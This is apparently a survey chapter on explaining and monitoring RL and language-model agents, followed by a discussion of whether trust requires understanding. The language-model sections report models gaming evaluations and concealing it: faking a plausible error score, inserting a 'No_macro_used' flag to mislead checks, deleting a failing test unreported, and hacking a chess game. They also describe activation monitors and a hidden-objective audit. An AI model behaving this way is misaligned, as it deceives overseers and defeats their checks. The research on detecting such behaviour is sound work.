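Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally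 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, the coin had always been at the far right, so going right had earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can both produce an excellent training score, but they have different causes. An agent that hacks a flawed reward keeps earning it. In CoinRun the reward function is correct, and the agent earns less as soon as the coin moves. A developer can therefore detect goal misgeneralisation with the original reward function, provided that the tests include a situation where pursuing the learned goal doesn't achieve the intended one. Such tests won't expose a reward hack if the developer scores them with the same faulty reward. A better reward function fixes reward hacking, but it would not have helped in CoinRun, where more varied training did.

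A low score in a new situation isn't enough to establish goal misgeneralisation, because the agent may simply have become incompetent. Langosco and colleagues therefore add a condition:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the agent's course of play, p_agent is the probability of that play if it came from something pursuing a goal, and p_device is its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal. The condition must hold on average in the new environment. These probabilities are usually impossible to calculate, so the researchers calculated them only for a small grid world and judged agents in the larger games by their behaviour.

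Success rates can mislead here too, because an agent running right will often bump into the coin without looking for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at staying alive, and it kept running after it missed a coin.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But varying the goal's position doesn't always work so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position during training, the agent still headed for the corner unless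 the cheese was spread over quite a large area.

Researchers discovered the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin, without using any explanation of the network. A saliency map might not have helped, because the coin always stood beside the wall at the end of the level in training. A bright patch there would fit an agent seeking either the coin or the end of the level. In Pong, by contrast, the readable decision tree gave researchers the idea of hiding the opponent.

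### Splitting the reward by source

Another Atari game, Kangaroo, has a faulty reward. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys.

Reward decomposition can show this kind of trade-off. The designers divide the reward function into named parts before training, and the agent learns a separate prediction for each. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, then

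Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)

with one term for each of the k sources of reward. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains, the method began as a way to make learning more efficient, and Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it as an explanation in 2019. An ordinary agent learns only the total, which hides the reasons for and against an action. The table uses invented figures for Kangaroo.

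| Source of expected reward | Stay and punch | Climb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 90 | 20 | +70 |
| Reaching the joey | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Losing a life | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| Total | 80 | 55 | +25 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers to stay, while the last column shows that it does so because the points for monkeys outweigh everything lost by not climbing. A designer can see that the rescue would have to be worth over 25 points more to change the decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) also splits expected outcomes by time, which would show whether the 90 points came from one large prize or a steady stream of small ones. The paper reports that such information helps designers adjust the reward.

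Reward decomposition is much better suited to detecting reward hacking than goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun has only one source of reward, so the method would attribute all the predicted reward to the coin, even for an agent about to run past it. The figures are also the agent's own predictions, which may be wrong. For example, an agent that has never reached the joey may not have learned how much reward the rescue brings.

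A faulty reward can be hard to repair even when the fault is understood. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and their agent then completed the level. In a skiing game, however, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it was meant to pass between. The agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

### Few tests on physical robots

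All these agents were software. Most experiments with saliency maps used Atari games, according to the most recent broad review, Saulières (2026), *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers published up to 2024. Of 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 55 compared their explanations with another method's, and only 55 ran a user study. The field has made some progress towards agents with readable policies. In 2020, Puiutta and Veith found that most methods imitated a complex policy with a simpler one. Saulières lists 34 works that do this and 54 with directly readable policies, though some of the 54 had other aims.

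One example in the survey uses reward decomposition to compare two speeds for a robot working with a person, showing what each speed gains and loses on four kinds of reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) argues for this approach over saliency maps, on the grounds that they ignore what the agent will do next, and gives the results to a language model. Such work may make a robot's choices easier to follow, but that is different from detecting reward hacking.

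*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) presents a method for detecting reward hacking in "embodied" AI, meaning systems that act through a body, but its experiments involved no robot. Sahoo and Junkin trained a small language model on 1,000 text samples and tested it on 50. Luo and colleagues did catch a physical arm exploiting its reward, by counting how often it opened the wrong drawer.

Testing explanations by intervention is also harder outside a game. Delfosse and colleagues could hide one paddle and leave every other pixel unchanged. Removing an object from a real table changes the shadows and the space the arm can move through, so a change in the robot's behaviour is harder to attribute to the missing object. Researchers can make cleaner changes in a simulator, but they then have to check that the physical robot responds the same way.

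## Explaining language-model agents: stated reasoning and internal activations

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which the agents that played Pong and Pinball could not do. Anyone can read this stated reasoning without special tools, but it explains an action only if it faithfully describes what led the model to act. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its internal activations. These are part of the computation, so they can't be inaccurate in the way stated reasoning can, but they are long lists of unlabelled numbers that somebody has to interpret.

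### What models write about their own cheating

A model's stated reasoning can reveal that it is trying to avoid suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a safety report on a model that the company gave only to selected partners. It describes a test in which the model found an exploit that cut its error on a research task almost to zero. The model wrote that a human reviewer might suspect cheating, and it submitted a version with an error of 0.89, still well within the pass mark. In another case, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to its task because its database search was too broad. It submitted that answer with a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

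At other times the stated reasoning leaves out why the model did something. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps in an application. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The variable had no function except, apparently, to mislead any automatic check. The model wrote nothing about a check or about why it had added the line.

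Researchers can show that a model's stated reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer by changing one detail and checking whether the answer changes without any mention of that detail. Karvonen and Marks did this with the names on CVs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code to the model's standing instructions that awarded points for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

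The line of code clearly affected the answer, but the model was replying with only a number, so it had little occasion to give its reasons. The behaviour also depended on the size of the promised reward, and it did not seem to occur in the version of the model that the public can use.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, point out that developers don't optimise models to explain themselves faithfully, and that only some of the steps a model writes down affect its answer. Training can also make stated reasoning less informative, and the companies behind most closed models show outsiders only a summary of it. A stated plan to cheat is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is cheating than the absence of one is evidence that it isn't.

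### Changing the game

In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya tried to find out why models cheat. They varied the situation and counted what the models did. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess against a strong program, and noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against an opponent that never made a mistake. The models played by typing commands into a computer, so they could also tamper with the game.

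The models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. They could also buy a hint that gave them the best move, which was a legitimate but expensive way to win. Before the real game, each model read the game's code, where it could notice loopholes, and lost a practice game, which showed it how strong the opponent was. These steps reduced two differences between models that were unrelated to their willingness to cheat.

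A win with one hint leaves 3 points if the hint deducts 7, and −1, the same as losing, if it deducts 11. Gerson and Aditya ran each model 20 times at each deduction. As the deduction increased, all three models bought fewer hints and cheated more, and at 11 points they almost never bought one. In both games, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Weaker models, such as o3-mini, often bought hints even at 11 points, so their choices revealed little about their goals.

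Gerson and Aditya describe this as cost-benefit analysis, but points can't have been the only consideration. Cheating wins the full 10 points, so an agent that pursued only points would cheat however few points it lost by using hints. The models favoured the legitimate route when hints lost them few points. Training might have made them reluctant to cheat, or they might have doubted that the hack would work, but the experiment can't show which.

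Both o3 and GPT-5 also cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one against a deliberately weak opponent. When the researchers only told the models that they had lost, o3's behavior changed little, and the effect on GPT-5 was weaker than that of a real loss. Someone who had tested only the wording of the prompt would have wrongly concluded that the opponent's strength made no difference to o3.

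To find the point at which a run turned towards cheating, Gerson and Aditya restarted it from different places. They measured the importance of an action Aᵢ as

importance(Aᵢ) = E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

Here m is an outcome, and E is its average over many reruns. The first average uses reruns that keep the action, and the second uses those that start just before it. The outcome was the share of runs that ended in a hint, out of those that ended in either a hint or a hack.

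For o3, the decisive choice was whether to try to read the opponent's code or go straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt produced only an error message. In one run, starting the practice game raised the share of hints from about 0.5 to about 0.8. That increase is only about twice the standard error, with 20 reruns per estimate, but the same choice mattered in all four runs examined. No such turning point was found for GPT-5.

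A summary of o3's reasoning suggests why a failed attempt to read the code might matter. Just before the attempt, o3 had written that it would ideally avoid hints to maximise its score. That aim might have led to both the attempt and the later cheating. The reruns kept each action together with the reasoning before it, so they can't show whether the action or the reasoning had the effect. The project took two weeks, cost about $3,000 and needed no access to the models' internals.

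### Splitting activations into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because the network stores many concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers build and use one as follows:

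1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations, h, at one layer.
2. An encoder calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary: f = ReLU(Wh + b). W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers, and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h.
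4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.
5. People, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers and the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, for a total strength of 2.8. It also equals 2 times the third direction, for a total strength of 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder towards it. If the third direction represents a particular idea in the language model, the autoencoder has isolated that idea.

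The training objective doesn't require a feature to match any human concept, and the feature's name is a guess based on examples. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such names help people in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and ran its transcripts through a different model whose autoencoder had about 262,000 features. Volunteers guessed which of two extracts came from later in training, with or without a description of something that had changed. A description of players dividing the map into spheres raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about switching to foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, partly because some extracts contained no such switch.

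The features also exposed a reward hack. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases, and it had learned to send duplicates. A careful designer might have predicted this from the reward function, but the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors.

### Detecting a hack while the model is writing

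Wilhelm and colleagues built a monitor to catch reward hacking before an answer reaches the user, and tested it on three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, such as stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader rewards. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations of the last four layers into features, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier gives a probability of hacking for every token of a new answer, and the monitor flags the answer if the average over all tokens and layers is at least 0.5.

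They then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, which they had trained on mixtures of the two kinds of example. The table gives F1 scores for the monitor and for GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. F1 combines the positive predictive value with the share of hacks caught, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
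|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret, partly because an F1 score depends on how common hacks are. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. A more basic problem is that the training labels recorded which version of a model had produced an activation, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The classifier may therefore partly detect other effects of the extra training, such as a change in style. The comparison with GPT-4o partly addresses this concern, but GPT-4o can also be wrong.

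The signal was strongest early in Llama's stated reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked activations only during the first half of the reasoning would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen. All the hacking examples came from a single collection, and the researchers had deliberately trained the models to hack. A model that learned to hack without such training might have quite different activations.

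### Reconstructing what training rewarded

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a different question: what must training have rewarded, given how it changed the model? Their method takes the formula that Luo and colleagues used to explain the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer, in which training multiplies each response's frequency by e^(reward/β) and rescales, and works backwards:

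reward = β × log(frequency after training / frequency before) + constant

Suppose a model gives one response 2% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, while another stays at 3%. The logarithms of the ratios of the new frequencies to the old are 1.39 and 0, so training seems to have rewarded the first response 1.39β more than the second.

In practice the researchers don't need these frequencies, because they train a new network on groups of five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network learns to give the highest score to the response from the trained model, and that score serves as the reconstructed reward. The network's final step is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so applying a sparse autoencoder to that layer splits the score into one contribution per feature. The researchers then use known examples of hacking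 to pick out the features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual to the reward.

To check the reconstruction, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models. The rank correlation between real and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They tested hack detection on three known problems: a synthetic one, needlessly long answers, and refusals of harmless requests. Given one hacked and one normal answer, the method scored the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time. Simpler methods did so 58% to 79% of the time, and the best of them was a simple rule applied to overlong answers. When the researchers penalised the suspicious features in further training, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused harmful ones about as often as before.

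The method needs between 100 and 500 examples of a hack, so it is not much use against one that nobody has noticed. Its features belong to the new network rather than the language model, so like any surrogate model, it may not reflect how the original works. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. They argue that a reward that explains the change in behaviour is enough for repairs, and the results on refusals support that, but such a reward is weaker evidence of what the language model computes.

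### Looking for a hidden aim

In 2025, Anthropic researchers created a test case with a known answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditors had to discover the model's underlying aim, which was to please the reward model that scored its answers.

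According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier investigations of this model depended on access to its training data. AI agents acting as auditors succeeded when they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when they used one trained on text without the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search for incriminating documents.

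Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that turns activations into text. They train two copies of the language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both learn to make the error small, which is possible only if the description carries much of the activation's information. The researchers measure success as

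share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of text. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a private code.

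However, the descriptions contain some invented details. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check such claims against the passage, but they had no equivalent record for checking claims about what the model was planning.

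The audit used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and varied its tools. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations could find the hidden aim without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

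More data did not always help the agents either. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, usually found them almost immediately, and the descriptions gave no further help. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

The test favoured the method because the model had read documents that named and described its own biases, so its activations could contain a ready-made phrase for the verbaliser to report. A model that learned through ordinary training to produce outputs its scorer rates highly might have no such phrase. The descriptions also depended on the choice of layer, and those from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, because the verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model.

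### Examining models before release

Anthropic has used these methods to investigate models before releasing them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the question contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The examples are stronger confirmation than another reading of the activations would have been, because they existed regardless of how anyone interpreted the activations.

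Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations during part of its training. It chose sparse-autoencoder features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts in which one of these features was more strongly active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. In one, the model searched for the files that specified how its work would be graded while a feature named "strategic manipulation" was active.

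In another flagged transcript, a feature for guilt and shame became active as the model emptied files it was supposed to delete. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting them, and emptying them was a valid solution. Anthropic still worried that rewarding this workaround might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The example suggests that we can't tell from a feature's name alone whether the model did anything wrong.

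Activations can also suggest that a model's misbehaviour was accidental. No worrying features were active when the model made the overly broad search that revealed its answer, which suggests that the search was an accident. Features related to cheating became active only after the answer appeared. But the absence of active features is weak evidence, since the autoencoder may lack a feature for the relevant concept. In one training task, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't mention this in its report. Descriptions of its activations referred to grading at about 10% of tokens, yet the researchers found no autoencoder feature for grading. Anthropic trusts the descriptions and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but the task's instructions had mentioned a reward, so some references to grading were to be expected.

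Anthropic did not test whether these signs of attention to a grader affected what the model did. Researchers can test for such an effect by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two at a single token made odd answers much more common, while a random change of the same kind had less effect, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. In a similar test with a rhyming couplet, replacing a planned "rabbit" with "mouse" worked only about half the time.

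Steering can also show that the obvious interpretation of a feature is wrong. An earlier version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and access keys while a feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching, as expected if the feature encouraged it. But strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then refused to continue on safety grounds. In some other cases, strengthening a feature moderately made misconduct more common, but strengthening it further made misconduct rarer. The name of a feature that is active during misconduct therefore doesn't show whether the feature is encouraging the misconduct or inhibiting it.

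A text description of one activation takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders need much less compute and are better suited to monitoring, while text descriptions are more useful for examining selected passages closely.

Developers also use activations to check whether a model treats a safety test as a test, since it might behave differently in real use. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this, usually without any mention in the text, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding work inside the company. When researchers suppressed the activation directions related to this behavior in an earlier version, the model misbehaved moderately more often in the audits, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it.

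For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judge model connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures count whole transcripts and use a different standard, so they can't be compared with the 7.6%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes them from the model's system card and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a model that suspects a test might act more cautiously than usual, or might take risks because it expects no real consequences, and counting how often it suspects a test can't show which it did.

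## Does trust in a model require understanding it?

Many people argue that nobody should trust a model they can't understand. Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, calls explainability a necessity in high-risk sectors and adds that people who understand a system are more likely to trust its decisions. But an explanation can also raise trust in a model that nobody should rely on, so the fact that people trust a model doesn't show that they should.

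### What it means to trust a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* considers several meanings of trust. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, understanding the model may produce it without serving any other purpose. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will do what people really want. A police force could trust a model to forecast crime accurately without trusting it to account for racial bias in its training data. Or trust might mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A human supervisor adds little if the model errs only where people would, but may be well worth keeping if it fails on cases that people find easy.

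*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. It defines both in relation to a "contract", the particular behaviour someone relies on, such as accuracy on adult patients or equal treatment of men and women. A model is trustworthy if it can meet the contract, and a person trusts it if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong.

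Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse, and measure again. Trust that came from the model's good predictions should fall, but trust that came from a polished interface will stay the same, so it was unwarranted even if the original model was good. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) also distinguishes warranted from unwarranted distrust, and concludes that researchers should aim for trust that fits the model, which sometimes means lowering it.

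According to Jacovi and colleagues, people can gain warranted trust in a model by following its reasoning and finding that it matches what they already consider good reasoning, or by seeing the model do well in an evaluation they have reason to trust. A doctor can earn trust in the same two ways, by citing respectable studies or by having a long record of correct diagnoses. Following the reasoning isn't enough by itself, because a layperson could trace every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer treatment and still not know whether the tree was any good.

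The argument that trust requires understanding can now be set out in full:

1. People should rely on a model for serious decisions only if they have good reason to believe it will do what they need, in the conditions where they will use it.
2. A good score on past cases doesn't give them that reason, because the model may have earned the score in a way that won't work in use.
3. Only knowing how the model reaches its outputs can fill the gap.
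4. Therefore, people should rely on a model for serious decisions only if they understand it.

Few people would deny that relying on a model requires good reasons, and the horse classifier that depended on a source tag shows that a score can mislead. The weak point is the word "only" in the third step, because if Jacovi and colleagues are right, a good enough evaluation could also fill the gap.

### The asthma rule

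Supporters of the argument often cite a medical project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. When one patient who died was compared with one who survived, the best network gave the patient who died the higher risk score 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

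A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that these patients probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster. Their treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home without that treatment.

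A test score couldn't have caught the problem, because the test patients came from the same records. About 11% of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose intensive care kept the death rate at 6% for those with asthma, and 20% of them would have died if they had stayed at home. A model that gave them a 6% risk would match the test data. It would go wrong only when a hospital acted on its prediction. Correcting the model would make its test score worse, since a predicted risk of 20% is too high for patients who received intensive care.

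The researchers decided that the neural networks were too dangerous to use on patients and chose logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could fix this in the logistic regression by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk.

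Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a learned function that a doctor can inspect as a graph. Suppose all the other terms for a patient add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. An asthma contribution of −0.3 would lower the risk to 7.6%, and changing it to +0.3 would raise the risk to 13%. A doctor can make that change without affecting any other part of the model.

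This model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression, so on these data the team didn't have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read. It contained the asthma pattern, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed the last two patterns, so the fear of undiscovered problems had been justified.

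However, the researchers did not look inside the neural networks. They inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because other models trained on the same records had. The inference is reasonable, and it means a team can get much of the benefit of a readable model by fitting one to its data as a check, even if it plans to use a black box. The doctors objected to the rule only because they already knew asthma was dangerous. If the misleading pattern had concerned a condition nobody understood, they might have read the rule and seen nothing wrong with it.

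The rule is still right for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should use the lower risk, because it is accurate for people who get the usual care.

### The case for relying on tests

Medicine also supplies the best examples for the view that trust does not require understanding. For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good reason to trust both drugs because patients who took them got better.

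Plausible theories have often been less reliable than this kind of evidence. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group and died at a higher rate. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

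Insisting on a model that people can read may also lead to deaths. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, and a black box detects 900 of them while a readable model detects 870, choosing the readable model leaves 30 more people undiagnosed. A hospital would need to expect a benefit large enough to justify those extra missed diagnoses.

Critics of black boxes may also be holding machines to a higher standard than people. An experienced radiologist can't list everything that made a shadow look like a tumour. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that the reasons people give for their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains made those decisions, so human explanations are post-hoc too. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict at all, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues observe that the legal system restrains their judgement by other means, such as making them deliberate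 together. A model is easier to check than a person in one respect, because a tester can run it on the same 10,000 cases before and after a change.

People who take this position can still require more than a good benchmark score. They can ask regulators to approve a model for one specific use, as they do with drugs, after a trial that compares it with current care and measures what happens to patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its results. On this view, the mistake in the pneumonia project was to ask a question the data couldn't answer. The records showed who died after the usual treatment, but hospitals needed to know who would die without it. A careful statistician could have noticed this from a description of the data, without examining any model.

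This is a good argument against the claim that only understanding can warrant trust, but it does not show that the pneumonia model's test score warranted trust. A drug trial is convincing because researchers give the drug to some patients and not others and compare the results. The pneumonia test set only recorded what had happened under existing practice. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk could have exposed the asthma rule, but asthmatic patients might have died. Reading the rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

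### What a good evaluation can miss

Jacovi and colleagues list three conditions an evaluation must meet to warrant trust. The data must represent the cases the model will face, those cases must not change much over time, and the measure of success must match what people are relying on the model to do.

Conditions change more for many models than for drugs. A drug that relieved pain last year will probably do so next year, but people can respond to a model in ways that make it less accurate. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of credit scores that reward a low ratio of debt to available credit. Borrowers can improve this ratio by asking for higher limits, which doesn't help them repay. A readable model makes such weaknesses easier to predict, but its results still need monitoring, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

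An evaluation can also repeat a mistake in the choice of target, such as the hospital software's use of costs in place of illness. Investigators need to know the target to catch that kind of mistake, and developers can disclose the target much more easily than the workings of a complicated model.

The clearest advantage of understanding a model is that it can reveal harms nobody has thought to test for. The pneumonia project's test set contained 4,352 patients. If a dangerous combination of conditions affects one patient in 10,000, a random test set of that size has a 65% chance of containing no such patient (0.9999⁴³⁵²). Even a common problem can go unnoticed if no one compares the right groups, as happened with chest pain. Someone who reads the model can notice an odd pattern without having guessed where to look.

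But this advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Their paper discusses only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. With a large neural network, people have to rely on attribution methods, which can contradict one another, or on the model's stated reasoning, which can leave out what influenced the answer. A false account of that reasoning gives people no more reason to trust the model than a polished interface does.

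It also matters who understands the model. An expert with weeks to examine a model can vouch for it to others, much as drug regulators do, and Jacovi and colleagues count this as a legitimate source of trust. A judge or loan officer usually has a few minutes and whatever explanation the software displays. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, help them make more accurate decisions with it, and help them justify those decisions. Researchers have tested similar claims in experiments, mostly with people recruited online.

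### More information and more trust

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) studied material that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone assess it. They built a model to predict who would pass the US bar exam, using records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates passed, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%).

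The researchers asked 83 participants to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Every participant saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and the name of the prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. Some also saw figures on the model's accuracy. Others saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with the rest of the data, and profiles of three similar candidates. This extra information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked.

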